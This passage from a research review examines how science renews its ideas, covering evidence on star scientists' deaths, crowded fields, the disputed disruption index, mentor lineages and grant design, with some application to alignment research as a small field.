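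Collaborators who outlive the star may still make entry harder. To examine this, Azoulay and colleagues took only the subfields of the more highly cited stars, where most of the entry had occurred, and split them at the median on each of several measures. The table shows how much papers by non-collaborators increased in each half.

| Measure before the star's death | Lower half | Upper half |
|---|---:|---:|
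| Similarity of the subfield's papers to the star's | 22% | 7% |
| Share of references to work within the subfield | 17% | 10% |
| How far coauthors form closed groups | 14% | 7% |
| Editorials written by the star's collaborators | 16% | 9% |
| Collaborators on NIH grant panels | 14% | −8% |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | 19% | 9% |

In every row, more outsiders entered where the subfield was looser, its members were less closely connected, or the star's collaborators were less powerful. The only negative figure, for collaborators on grant panels, is very uncertain (confidence interval about −23% to +11%) because it rests on 1,552 of the nearly 17,000 subfields.

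In subfields where the star's former collaborators wrote more editorials or held more of the funding, the best estimate is a rise of about 9%, roughly half as large as elsewhere. *The Social Abduction of Science* (2021) therefore goes too far in reporting that the influx "did not occur" where collaborators kept editorial influence or control of funding.

This evidence about mechanisms is weaker than the main result. The timing of a star's death is close to random, but whether a subfield is tightly knit or its star heavily funded is not, and such subfields probably differ from others in many ways. The economists say these comparisons show correlation, not causation. So the study gives fairly strong evidence that outsiders enter a subfield after its star dies and do influential work there, but only suggestive evidence that the star's eminence had deterred them.

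An observer who looked for signs of lock-in in these subfields, such as biased editors or hostile grant panels, would usually have found none, since hardly any of the stars held such positions. Low entry by outsiders was a real sign that something other than evidence was shaping the work, but recognizing it as one required seeing how entry changed after a star died, relative to a comparison group.

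### What the collaborators lost

The fall in collaborators' output could mean that they had depended on the star's connections or on her ideas. An earlier study, *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008), followed the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly, a total of 5,267 pairs of coauthor and star. It matched each coauthor with a similar scientist whose star collaborator had not died. The coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

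Coauthors' output fell more steeply after a star's death if they worked on topics close to the star's or if the star was more heavily cited. Coauthors of the best-connected stars had no larger a decline than others, although they should have had the largest if coauthors had mainly benefited from a star's influence. The stars' former trainees had no larger a decline either. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas.

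The 5 to 8% refers to everything a coauthor published, while the 20.7% in the later study covers only papers in the star's subfields. The samples and measures differ, so one can't subtract one figure from the other, but the gap suggests that many collaborators also moved to other topics. That is partly what one would expect of people whose commitment to an approach depended on how well it was going. It also means that the star's death, even if it relieved the subfields of a burden, took away someone who had been making the people around her more productive.

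In *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, Si and Wang (2026) retested how a star's death affects collaborators, using 63 unexpected deaths between 1995 and 2008 and 9,263 pairs of collaborators. They compared the journals in which each member of a pair had published to measure how far apart their expertise was. Only collaborators with expertise close to the star's produced significantly less high-quality work afterward. The number of papers fell both for this group and for collaborators with very distant expertise, who may have relied on the star for skills they could not easily find elsewhere. Those in between were the least affected.

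This supports the view that stars supply ideas, but Si and Wang did not study newcomers, so it does not test the 8.6% figure. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) uses subfields from the research on star deaths to study a different question, so it is not an independent check of the result.

### Were the fields better off?

A working-paper version of the 2019 study by Azoulay and colleagues concluded in its abstract that star scientists tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". The published abstract omits this judgement, and the published paper makes much more cautious claims about whether science gains from the change.

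The newcomers did not publish more in total, which is one reason for caution. Their extra papers in the dead star's subfields replaced papers they would otherwise have written elsewhere, and nobody knows how valuable those would have been. The study also compares the newcomers' work with the stars' final years, by which time the stars had already done a great deal for their subfields. Azoulay and colleagues add that a dominant figure may be useful when a field is young, because shared assumptions let people build on each other's results, and that the prospect of leading a field may encourage scientists to take risks. They decline to draw policy conclusions.

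In "Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?", Azoulay et al. warn against applying their results outside the academic life sciences, where most people work in small, partly independent subfields. They expect insiders to succeed the star in fields that need expensive, specialised equipment, because insiders control access to it. They think change may meet less resistance in fields such as pure mathematics, where people work alone or in very small groups. They leave open what happens in industrial research, which is guided partly by market signals. Alignment research includes both company teams that use costly computing and theorists who need little equipment, so the effect of losing a leading figure could differ considerably across the field.

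## Do fields renew their ideas less as they grow and age?

A subfield seldom loses its leading scientist, but most fields grow and their members get older. Some of the largest studies of scientific papers suggest that growth hinders the renewal of ideas, even though it gives a field more people to try new ones. Nearly all of these studies rely on citations, and researchers still disagree about how well citations measure new ideas.

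### Crowded fields

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that publishing too many papers can slow a field's progress. Reviewers and readers with too much to read stop judging each new idea on its merits and instead classify it by how it relates to work they already know. Authors respond by tying their papers to famous ones and avoiding ideas that are hard to connect to known work.

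New ideas also compete for attention. An idea usually spreads gradually, as readers find it in the references of other papers. If too many ideas arrive at once, each may catch on with only a few people before something else distracts them. Chu and Evans compare this to dropping sand on a pile so fast that the small slides interfere with one another and no single grain can set off a large slide.

"Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" analyzed 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, with 1.8 billion citations, across 241 subjects in the Web of Science database. It measured a field's size by the number of papers published in a year. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of the field's citations and the least-cited half received 43.7%. At 100,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 16.7% and the least-cited half received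 slightly more than 20%. In the largest fields, the top papers kept their citations from year to year, while papers just outside the top 1% lost about 17% of theirs annually.

The table gives their estimates for a small field and a very large one.

| Measure | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
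| Median time for a successful paper to reach the most-cited 0.1% | 9 years | under 1 year |
| Papers with a disruption score above zero | 49% | 13% |
| Papers in the top 5% for disruption | 8.8% | 0.6% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the ranking stayed exactly the same. The second row refers to papers from 1980 that did reach the top, which was less likely in a large field. Chu and Evans take the short times there as a sign that papers no longer rise by gradually gathering readers. (The disruption score comes up again below.)

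Part of the difference in the first row could be due to chance. A paper that averages ten citations a year will often get seven or thirteen, which may move it many places in a small field's ranking. One that averages a thousand will rarely stray from that by more than 6 or 7%. The ranking would therefore look steadier in a large field even if its readers were just as open to new ideas.

A steady ranking doesn't have to mean stagnation either. The most-cited article in molecular biology, published in 1976, describes a way to measure how much protein a sample contains. It has ranked first every year since 1982, but Chu and Evans admit that the field is hardly stagnant. Biologists may cite the article because the method is a basic tool in their work.

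Age is another difficulty, because fields tend to grow as they get older. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans say they cannot directly rule out that a small new field may try various lines of work until it settles on a fruitful one, which then supports its growth. That convergence would be justified, and it is roughly what happened to the electricians after Franklin. Chu and Evans argue, but have not measured, that a field's first canon is unlikely to remain the best basis for exploration for many decades.

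They could, however, allow for the calendar year and for lasting differences between fields. With those adjustments, a tenfold increase in papers per year raised the correlation in the first row by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing did. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would raise it by about 0.18, but the gap in the table is 0.49. So field size still seems to matter, but much less than the simple comparison suggests.

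Their best evidence for the overload mechanism comes from tracking individual authors in electrical engineering. When the field was ten times larger, the same author's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to the most-cited 0.1% of papers. The field's current size mattered far more than its size when the author entered. If this is right, crowding also changes how established researchers cite, so a field can't solve the problem by waiting for a new generation.

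### The disruption index

The last two rows of the table use the disruption index, also called the CD index, which many studies of scientific renewal rely on. To calculate it for a paper, one takes the papers published over the next few years and counts three groups:

- F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
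- R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The index is then:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

Suppose five later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both it and its references, and three cite only the references. The index is (5 − 2)/10 = 0.3. It ranges from −1, when every later paper cites both, to 1, when every later paper cites only the new one. As in the study of star deaths, a high score suggests that the paper has replaced older work.

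There is some support for treating the disruption index as a measure of innovation. Scientists interviewed for *Innovation by Displacement* described breakthroughs more as replacing dominant ideas than as combining ideas in a new way. But Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper with only three citations can score well. If two of the citing papers don't cite its references and the third does, it gets (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33, which is too little evidence to call it a breakthrough. They argue that the index records a change in what people cite, which can have many causes.

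### Has science become less disruptive?

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less disruptive. Their study covered 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Across various disciplines, the average disruption index fell by around 90% between 1945 and 2010, to nearly zero, according to Curry and Waltman's *Disruption eruption* (2026). The finding soon came up in Congressional hearings and in speeches by White House officials, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*.

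One objection is that databases often lack a paper's references. Suppose the new paper's reference list were missing in the example above. The database would then show nobody citing those references, so all seven papers that cite the new one would count towards F, and the index would rise from 0.3 to 1. If older records have more of these gaps, average disruption will appear to fall as record-keeping improves.

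Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found 972,161 papers with a score of 1 in the 2023 study's data. A fault in the plotting software had left these papers out of its histograms, but its averages included them. Without them, the decline for papers almost vanished. The decline for patents shrank substantially but did not disappear. Holst and colleagues also took a random sample of 100 papers with a score of 1 and no recorded references from SciSciNet, an open database, and checked the originals. They found that 93 did have references.

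Longer reference lists can produce a decline even when the records are complete. If the paper in the example had cited many more works, more later papers would have happened to cite one of them. Raising R alone from 3 to 33 would lower the index from 0.3 to 0.075. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, argue that reference lists have grown so much that the index is unsuitable for comparing different periods. According to The Economist, their later reanalysis suggested that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

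Park, Leahey and Funk defend their finding in a reply to critics, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). The reply uses the critics' preferred database and excludes every paper without references, but still finds that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. Over the same period, the average age of cited work rose by 13.2 points and team size by 28.

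They also dispute the critics' data. About a fifth of the SciSciNet entries that they could match to another database were not research. These included millions of editorials and letters, 456 *For Dummies* guides and 26 Dr. Seuss books, which have no references to record. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues looked up, 48 were also in Web of Science, the main source for the 2023 study, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. This is a good answer to the claim that the original data are full of missing references, but a weaker answer to the finding that the original decline for papers nearly disappears when the perfect scores are removed.

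The two sides also disagree about a test that shuffles citations at random but keeps each paper's number of references and citations the same. Holst and colleagues found almost the same decline in the shuffled data, which suggests that the structure of the records produces it. Park and colleagues respond that shuffling leaves R essentially unchanged, so the real and shuffled curves are bound to look alike. When they leave R out of the index, it declines only in the real data.

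With tens of millions of papers, even a tiny decline would be statistically significant, so the size of the decline matters more. Using their critics' statistical model, Park and colleagues find that the index for papers fell by 0.082. They compare this with the gap between an average paper, at 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, at 0.131. The comparison makes the decline look very large, but it also shows that Nobel-winning work scores only 0.09 above average work on a scale two units long.

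*Nature* published the critique and the reply together on 12 August 2026. By then the critique had a milder title, which says only that artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline. Vincent Ginis, who led the critics, says in an announcement by his university in Brussels, VUB (2026), that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, but that this doesn't show science becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, counts more than 100 studies that found a decline, some without using citations. But many of them use the same index or databases. *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition* (Yu, Rahwan and Jia, 2025), for example, finds a decline across 53.8 million papers, but it too uses the disruption index and Web of Science.

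Curry and Waltman, who don't take sides, say the exchange has not settled the matter. They partly blame closed data, because Park and colleagues were not allowed to share their Web of Science records, so others could not simply rerun the analysis. There may well have been some decline, but the figure of around 90% is too uncertain to rely on.

The dispute also weakens the last two rows of Chu and Evans's table. Missing references would push papers' scores above zero, and longer reference lists would pull scores down. Either could create a false link between scores and field size if it differed between small and large fields. Their results on citation inequality and on the stability of the most-cited list don't use the index.

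### Do scientists become more conservative?

In a *Science* article published in May 2026, Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans studied the careers of 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020. Steimer (2026) reports in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* that the average age of the work a scientist cites rises by about a month for every year of their career. That adds up to little more than three years over a 40-year career. Older scientists were better at linking previously unconnected work, but their papers were less disruptive. Evans says that older scientists "actively fight against" new ideas, a much stronger claim than reference lists can support.

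Larrègue and Gingras wrote their critique of the disruption index in response to this study, which had contrasted China and India, where scientists are younger and scores are higher, with the United States and Britain. When they added the missing labels to the study's chart, the highest-scoring countries were Iraq, where 57.5% of papers scored above zero, and Nigeria, with 56%. China had only 26.9%, although its scientists were about as early in their careers. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may reflect the citing habits of small or underfunded research systems.

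They also question the study's natural experiment. American universities lost the right to impose mandatory retirement in 1994, and Cui and colleagues concluded that this made American scientists cite older work than British ones. But the difference was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years. References had also been getting older in both countries for decades.

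Another possible explanation for the link between age and disruption is that disruptive researchers leave academia earlier, as a professor quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Why Do Older Scientists Become More Conservative?* suggests. This can't account for the whole pattern, because the decline also appears among 64,385 scientists who all had careers of at least 40 years. A more serious problem is that these scientists' early papers are decades older than their late ones, so any fall in the index over calendar time would look like an effect of ageing unless only papers from the same year are compared.

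*资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”*, a report in the newspaper *China Science Daily* (Wang, 2026), describes a study published in October 2026 of about 206,000 researchers with careers of more than 40 years. Highly disruptive papers again became rarer as careers went on. But the chance of publishing a disruptive paper that later work did not displace rose from about 1% at the start of a career to 2.2% after 40 years.

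Physics World's *Experienced scientists produce more persistently disruptive research, finds study* (2026) presents this finding as a challenge to the idea that scientists become less innovative with age, but it could equally be a sign of entrenchment. Senior scientists get more citations, press coverage and funding, and the study's researchers think this may help their papers stay disruptive for longer. Young researchers with a disruptive idea may also invite a senior colleague to co-author the paper, as one outside scientist told *China Science Daily*, so it is hard to know whose idea it was.

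These studies show fairly consistently that scientists cite older work as they age, but none shows that ageing scientists hold a field back. The tendency to cite older work would matter most in a field that recruits few new people.

### More papers from the same people

AI tools could crowd a field even if the number of scientists in it doesn't grow. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers had used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But the range of topics studied was 4.63% smaller with AI, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

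The figures for individuals probably overstate how much AI helps a given scientist, since ambitious and well-funded people may adopt it sooner. The narrowing is harder to explain that way, but it is also much smaller than the individual gains, and a field could have good reasons for it if AI works better on some problems than on others. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards topics with plenty of data. A scientist who moves to those topics benefits even if the field would do better to spread out. Kitcher's chemists, by contrast, were led by their ambition to divide themselves between two methods.

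### A field of about a thousand people

Alignment research has roughly a thousand people and grows by a fifth or more each year. If they publish about a thousand papers a year, the field is at the small end of the range Chu and Evans studied, where the most-cited list changes considerably from year to year. At 20% annual growth, the field would take nearly 13 years to become ten times as large. By Chu and Evans's estimates, that growth would raise the list's year-to-year correlation by about 0.09, and the passage of time would add another 0.08. Starting from 0.25, the correlation would reach about 0.42, still far below the 0.74 of the largest fields.

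This is only a rough guide, because it applies averages from 241 subjects to a single young field. Output could also grow faster than the number of researchers. If AI tools tripled what each researcher publishes, that alone would increase output as much as six years of 20% growth.

It is also unclear whether the size of alignment research or of AI as a whole matters more. AI is among the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data, and alignment researchers who read its literature and send papers to its conferences depend on reviewers who are as overloaded as any. They may feel pressure to tie their work to famous machine learning papers even though their own specialty is small. Alignment researchers who publish mainly for each other would feel less pressure to do so. But Park and colleagues cite several studies in which disruptiveness rose in young or fast-changing fields, including AI,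 so a large field need not stagnate.

Ageing is unlikely to be a problem for alignment research soon. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, which analysed 1.5 million papers, found that fields in their early stages have small teams of early-career researchers. In a field that grows by 20% a year, at least 60% of the members will have joined in the past five years. A field of a thousand people would then have at most 400 members with longer experience to train the 200 or more who join the following year.

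## Do students stay inside their mentors' ideas?

When a few hundred people train nearly everyone who joins a field, newcomers may pick up their teachers' research problems and assumptions along with their skills. Mentors may even prefer this. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) mentions an older study of 62 highly productive mentors, who overwhelmingly named as their most successful students those whose careers closely resembled their own. The paper's own data on tens of thousands of scientists suggest that these mentors were wrong, since the students who went on to win prizes tended to have moved further from their mentors' topics.

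### Family trees and topic maps

This research starts from academic genealogies, family trees with mentors in place of parents. The Mathematics Genealogy Project records PhD supervisors, and its editors review every change. The Academic Family Tree, which began with neuroscience in 2005, relies on volunteers and also covers postdoctoral training, the temporary research posts that many scientists take after a PhD. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) reports that the first held about 230,000 entries and the second about 700,000. The Academic Family Tree over-represents Americans and neuroscientists.

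Once researchers have linked the people in a tree to their papers, they can measure how close a student's topics are to the mentor's. Liénard and colleagues did this by counting the words in each scientist's abstracts, giving more weight to words that appear in few other abstracts, and reducing the counts to 400 numbers per paper. They then averaged these numbers for each scientist and treated two scientists as similar if their averages formed similar patterns. They left out joint papers, which would make any pair look alike.

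Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, used citations instead. They linked two papers whenever a later paper cited both, and treated each cluster of linked papers as a topic. They called a mentor's topic primary if it contained more of the mentor's papers than the median topic, and secondary otherwise. A topic counted as new if only the student published on it.

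Both methods measure subject matter rather than paradigms, so they can show whether students change topics but are poor evidence about whether students question what they learned. A student who spent her career attacking her mentor's theory would look like a close follower, because she would use much the same words as her mentor and appear in the same reference lists. A student who applied the mentor's assumptions to a new subject would look independent.

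Xing and colleagues applied their method to about 500,000 mentor-student pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. Leaving the mentor's topics altogether was the rarest pattern. The most-cited fifth of students were less likely than the rest to stay entirely within their mentor's topics, but also slightly less likely to leave them all.

### Who does best

Good students find good mentors, so a famous mentor's successful students might have succeeded anywhere. To deal with this, Ma and colleagues sorted mentors into groups of six who were similar on 11 attributes, including citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. The sample covered 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, and included the future winners' students only if they had graduated before their mentor won.

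Students of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win prizes themselves as students of the other mentors. After adjustment for other differences, such as the students' own citations, having a future prizewinner as a mentor still roughly doubled the odds.

In the same model, students were more likely to win prizes if their topics differed more from their mentor's and if they had written a smaller share of their papers with their mentor. The size of the second effect is unclear because the paper's text and its table of results disagree. A student who wrote 40% of their papers with their mentor would have 36% lower odds of a prize than one who wrote 10%, according to the text, or 56% lower odds, according to the table.

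The matching made the mentors comparable, but students who left a topic may still have differed from those who stayed, so this part of the result isn't necessarily causal. The share of joint papers also depends on the length of a career, and the model doesn't adjust for the number of papers. Ten papers with a supervisor are half of a 20-paper career but a tenth of a 100-paper one. Ma and colleagues also suggest that joint papers may make a student look dependent, in which case prizes would favour students who left even when their science was no better.

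In *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?*, Rosenfeld and Maksimov (2022) found a similar pattern among 3,401 computer scientists. Those who stopped publishing with their supervisor almost as soon as they graduated had an average h-index of 24, compared with 22 for those who stopped gradually and 20 for those who carried on. (An h-index of 24 means 24 papers with at least 24 citations each.) But the early leavers had already been more independent as students, writing 49% of their papers with their supervisor, against 69% for those who carried on. We therefore can't tell from these results whether a less independent student would gain by making the same break.

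Ma and colleagues fitted a straight line, which can't show whether a student can move too far from the mentor's work. Xing and colleagues fitted a curve and found that, in all three disciplines, students' citations peaked at a moderate distance from the mentor. Students who eventually overtook their mentors typically became known early in their careers for work on the mentor's secondary topics, then opened new ones. Both studies could be right if most students stay closer to their mentors than the distance at which citations peak.

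The curve has a serious gap because it includes only people whose careers lasted at least 30 years. It leaves out someone who began working independently at 28 and never found a job, and someone who stayed too close to a mentor's ideas and failed to stand out.

### Learning from two mentors

Liénard and colleagues did include people who left. They studied 18,856 life scientists who had both a PhD mentor and a postdoctoral mentor. They counted scientists as successful if they later trained at least one person, which usually requires a stable post. According to the database, about 60% never trained anyone. Scientists were more likely to succeed if their early papers resembled both mentors' work, and less likely if the two mentors' work was similar. Those who connected two different lines of research apparently did best.

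They measured similarity only from papers published before the training ended, so later success can't have caused it. Doing work similar to a mentor's therefore seems to help people get established, while doing less similar work is associated with winning prizes much later. This fits the path Xing and colleagues describe, in which students start at the edge of their mentor's research area and move outwards.

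Combining ideas may not fully explain the students' success. Liénard and colleagues acknowledge that two dissimilar mentors also know different people, and so can help a student pursue more jobs. In the study's model, the mentors' seniority and the number of people they had trained predicted success better than any feature of the papers.

Having mentors with different expertise may also be a gamble. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Having several supervisors helped, but having supervisors with diverse expertise raised both the chance of later training many students and the chance of training none. People worried about lock-in in their field may want more researchers to take this gamble than would choose to.

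### Ideas, selection or access

Students may work on their mentors' topics because they absorbed the mentors' ideas, because the two chose each other for shared interests, or because mentors control access to jobs and journals. Only the last is direct lock-in, since those students would leave if leaving did less harm to their careers. Absorbing a mentor's ideas could still produce lock-in over time if students never learned an alternative. If students and mentors chose each other for shared interests, mentors don't change anyone's mind, but a field with few mentors will admit a narrow range of students.

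Students certainly select their mentors to some extent. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed American Nobel laureates and found that most had chosen their mentors carefully, according to *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships*. Many had worked under another laureate, usually before either had won the prize.

The evidence on access is harder to interpret. *The Chaperone Effect in Scientific Publishing* (Sekara, Deville et al., 2018) covers the last authors of 6.1 million papers in 386 journals. Some had published in the same journal before, but only in a junior position, and the researchers call them "chaperoned". Others were new to the journal. The researchers divided the number of chaperoned authors by the number of new ones, then divided that ratio by the one they got after shuffling the order of names on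 every paper. A value above 1 means that chaperoned authors are more common, relative to new ones, than chance would produce.

| Journals | Chaperone effect |
|---|---:|
| Mathematics | 0.73 |
| Physics | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 1.01 |
| Medicine | 1.21 |
| Biology | 1.41 |
| *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* | 1.68 |

Sekara and colleagues count a group leader as "chaperoned" if they had earlier published in the same journal as a junior author. The senior author of that earlier paper need not be powerful. The researchers expected that if *Nature*'s editors held unknown group leaders to a higher standard, the few papers accepted from them would be unusually good, but those papers received only half as many citations as the others. Junior authors may learn how to write for *Nature*, or readers may cite names they know. The study has no data on rejected papers and doesn't account for good students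 finding good mentors.

Academic lineages look most powerful in lists of prizewinners. *The Nobel family* (Tol, 2024) places 696 of 727 Nobel laureates in the sciences and economics in a single academic family tree. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because if every scientist trained three others, one person would have 59,049 descendants in the tenth generation alone, so many ordinary scientists must belong to the same tree. An earlier version, *The Nobel Family* (2023), more informatively counts 360 cases in which a laureate's student also became a laureate. Access to nominators may contribute to this, at least in economics, where living laureates can nominate their own former students. But Tol also finds that laureates are less concentrated in academic families now than they used to be.

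*Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that jobs are concentrated too, with stark inequalities in how many American professors each university produces. This is a weak sign of intellectual narrowness, since a large university may house several rival schools of thought.

Records of who mentored whom are not enough to separate selection, transmission and access. Assigning students to mentors at random would remove selection, but Ma and colleagues rule it out because it could harm careers. It also would not separate transmission from access, because the same mentor would teach the student and write the reference letters. Comparing what students wrote before and after meeting their mentors would show how much they already had in common with them.

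A mentor's death after training has ended better isolates the effect of access, because former students lose the mentor's influence but keep what they learned. If they then drift away from the mentor's topics faster than similar students of living mentors, that influence was probably part of what kept them there. The closest existing evidence is the study of stars who died suddenly, which found that former trainees' output fell no more than that of the stars' other coauthors. This gives the access explanation little support, but the study measured how much trainees published, not whether they changed topics.

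The matched comparison by Ma and colleagues is also evidence against access as the reason future prizewinners' students did better. Those students got first jobs at similarly ranked universities and started more slowly, with 28 citations a year against 37 for the other mentors' students. They pulled ahead only about ten years after graduating. A mentor's connections should have helped most at the beginning, so a skill whose benefits take time to appear seems a more likely explanation. Selection could also explain the result, because some students may have recognised an exceptional scientist long before a prize committee did.

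### What lineages are good for

Zuckerman called this kind of skill "tacit information". It includes knowing which problems to choose, how to frame a question and how to answer a reviewer. People find it hard to write down and mostly learn it by working alongside someone who has it. The skill carries over to new problems, which may be why future prizewinners' students were more likely to pioneer topics of their own.

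An academic lineage can pass on skill without passing on a doctrine. LSE's *Nobel dynasties* (2024) reports that 82 of 87 economics laureates share an academic ancestor, and that Karl Knies is the most central figure in the tree. Knies belonged to the German historical school, which distrusted abstract theory, yet many of his academic descendants won their prizes for that kind of work.

Working with an eminent scientist early in a career may help researchers with few advantages the most. In *Achieving competitive advantage in academia through early career coauthorship with top scientists* (2019), junior researchers in one less advantaged group had a 27.2% chance of becoming top scientists if they had written a paper with one, and 15.7% otherwise. Coauthorship made no difference for those with the strongest early records.

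Leaving a mentor's topic too soon could harm a student's career, because a slow start is hard to recover from. Times Higher Education's *Late blooming in STEM careers 'almost never happens'* (2026) reports that among 320,564 scientists who had published for at least 25 years, very few of those with low early output ever rose to the top. A student who needs three years to learn a new subject may run out of funding before then, even if the move would eventually have succeeded.

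### What a short fellowship would have to resemble

Many newcomers to alignment research train in fellowships that last months, but these studies cover mentorships that last years. The median PhD in Rosenfeld and Maksimov's data took four years, and life scientists who finished postdoctoral training in 2015 had averaged 4.1 years in it. The findings on tacit skill would apply only if a fellow worked closely with an experienced researcher for long enough to see projects chosen, abandoned and rewritten. Uzzi told Kellogg Insight that he worried about remote work for this reason.

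The mentor would also need time for each fellow. In the study by Ma and colleagues, students who shared a mentor with many others were less likely to win prizes. *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that students from large groups were less likely to stay in academia, but those who stayed did better.

The findings on combined mentorship fit some fellows much better than others. A neuroscientist with a doctorate who spends a fellowship with an interpretability researcher resembles the people Liénard and colleagues studied, because she has two sets of ideas to connect. But a fellow with no earlier research experience has only the mentor's ideas to draw on.

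What happens after the fellowship probably matters even more. Successful students moved away from their mentors' ideas over many years, while they had posts or grants that let them do so. A fellow who has to find a job within weeks, with only one project and one reference letter, has good reason to propose more work of the same kind. The fellowship would then resemble the start of a PhD without the years in which students become independent, and the mentor's control over access would matter more than it seems to in academic science.

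One advantage of short fellowships for research on this question is that a few months with a second-choice mentor would do much less harm than a whole doctorate with one. A programme could therefore ask applicants to name several mentors they would be happy with and choose one at random. It could then follow everyone for a decade, including those who leave the field, and compare their topics with those of their assigned mentors and the other mentors they named.

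## How do grants and peer review steer what gets studied?

A researcher who wants to move away from a mentor's topics usually needs funding for the new work. In American biomedicine, the funder is most often the NIH, which once funded 60% of applications and now funds about 10%, according to Statecraft's *What’s Wrong with NIH Grants?*, an interview with former NIH deputy director Mike Lauer. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) cites evidence that scientists drop between a third and a half of the projects that funders turn down. Funders can therefore narrow a field without meaning to, by preferring some kinds of proposal to others.

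### Funding a person instead of a project

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work but thought the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, would almost certainly fail. They approved the grant and advised him to drop that project. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway, knowing he would lose his funding if he had nothing to show at renewal. The project succeeded within four years, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for it.

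*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding research to see whether scientists would take risks like this more often if failure did them less harm. The standard NIH grant pays for a specified project, usually for three to five years, and the money stops if reviewers refuse to renew it. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, chooses people to fund and lets them change projects freely. It appoints most investigators for five years, usually renews them at least once, and pays for two more years if it lets them go.

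The institute does seem to tolerate early failure. It ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remaining ones at the second. An investigator's recent output affected the decision only at the second review.

The study followed 73 Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 and compared them with 393 biologists who had won early-career prizes. The prizes were too small to fund a laboratory, so the winners still depended on grants such as the NIH's. But the Hughes investigators had better records to begin with, averaging 8.5 papers in the most-cited 1%, against 3.7 for the prizewinners.

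Azoulay and colleagues used propensity-score weighting to deal with this. They first estimated each scientist's chance *p* of a Hughes appointment from earlier highly cited papers, NIH funding, sex, degree and type of laboratory. They then weighted each prizewinner in proportion to *p*/(1 − *p*), so that a prizewinner with a 50% chance counted four times as much as one with a 20% chance. They left out four Hughes investigators whose records no prizewinner could match, and 45 prizewinners who had almost no chance of appointment. Finally, they used difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups' output changed.

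The table shows how much more the Hughes investigators' output rose, with and without the weighting.

| Papers | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 19% | 39% |
| Most-cited 25% | 24% | 31% |
| Most-cited 5% | 34% | 55% |
| Most-cited 1% | 44% | 97% |

In every column, the largest gains are in the most-cited papers, but their size is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 97% figure runs from about 23% to 215%. The two groups' output stayed close for about three years after appointment and separated only after four or five, so a scientist on a three-year grant would have faced renewal before the difference appeared.

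Hughes investigators also published roughly a third more flops, which the economists defined as papers that ranked lower for citations than anything the scientist had published before appointment. This is weaker evidence of risk-taking than it looks, because by the same method the investigators published about 25% more papers overall. Flops therefore made up only a slightly larger share of their work.

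The economists tested whether the investigators changed direction by comparing the subject keywords on each scientist's papers from 1986–1994 with those from 1998–2006. Among Hughes investigators, 8.5% of the later keywords had appeared on their own earlier papers, compared with 10.4% among prizewinners. The difference remains after the weighting, but it is small, and both groups had moved far from their earlier topics. The investigators' keywords were also slightly newer to science, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

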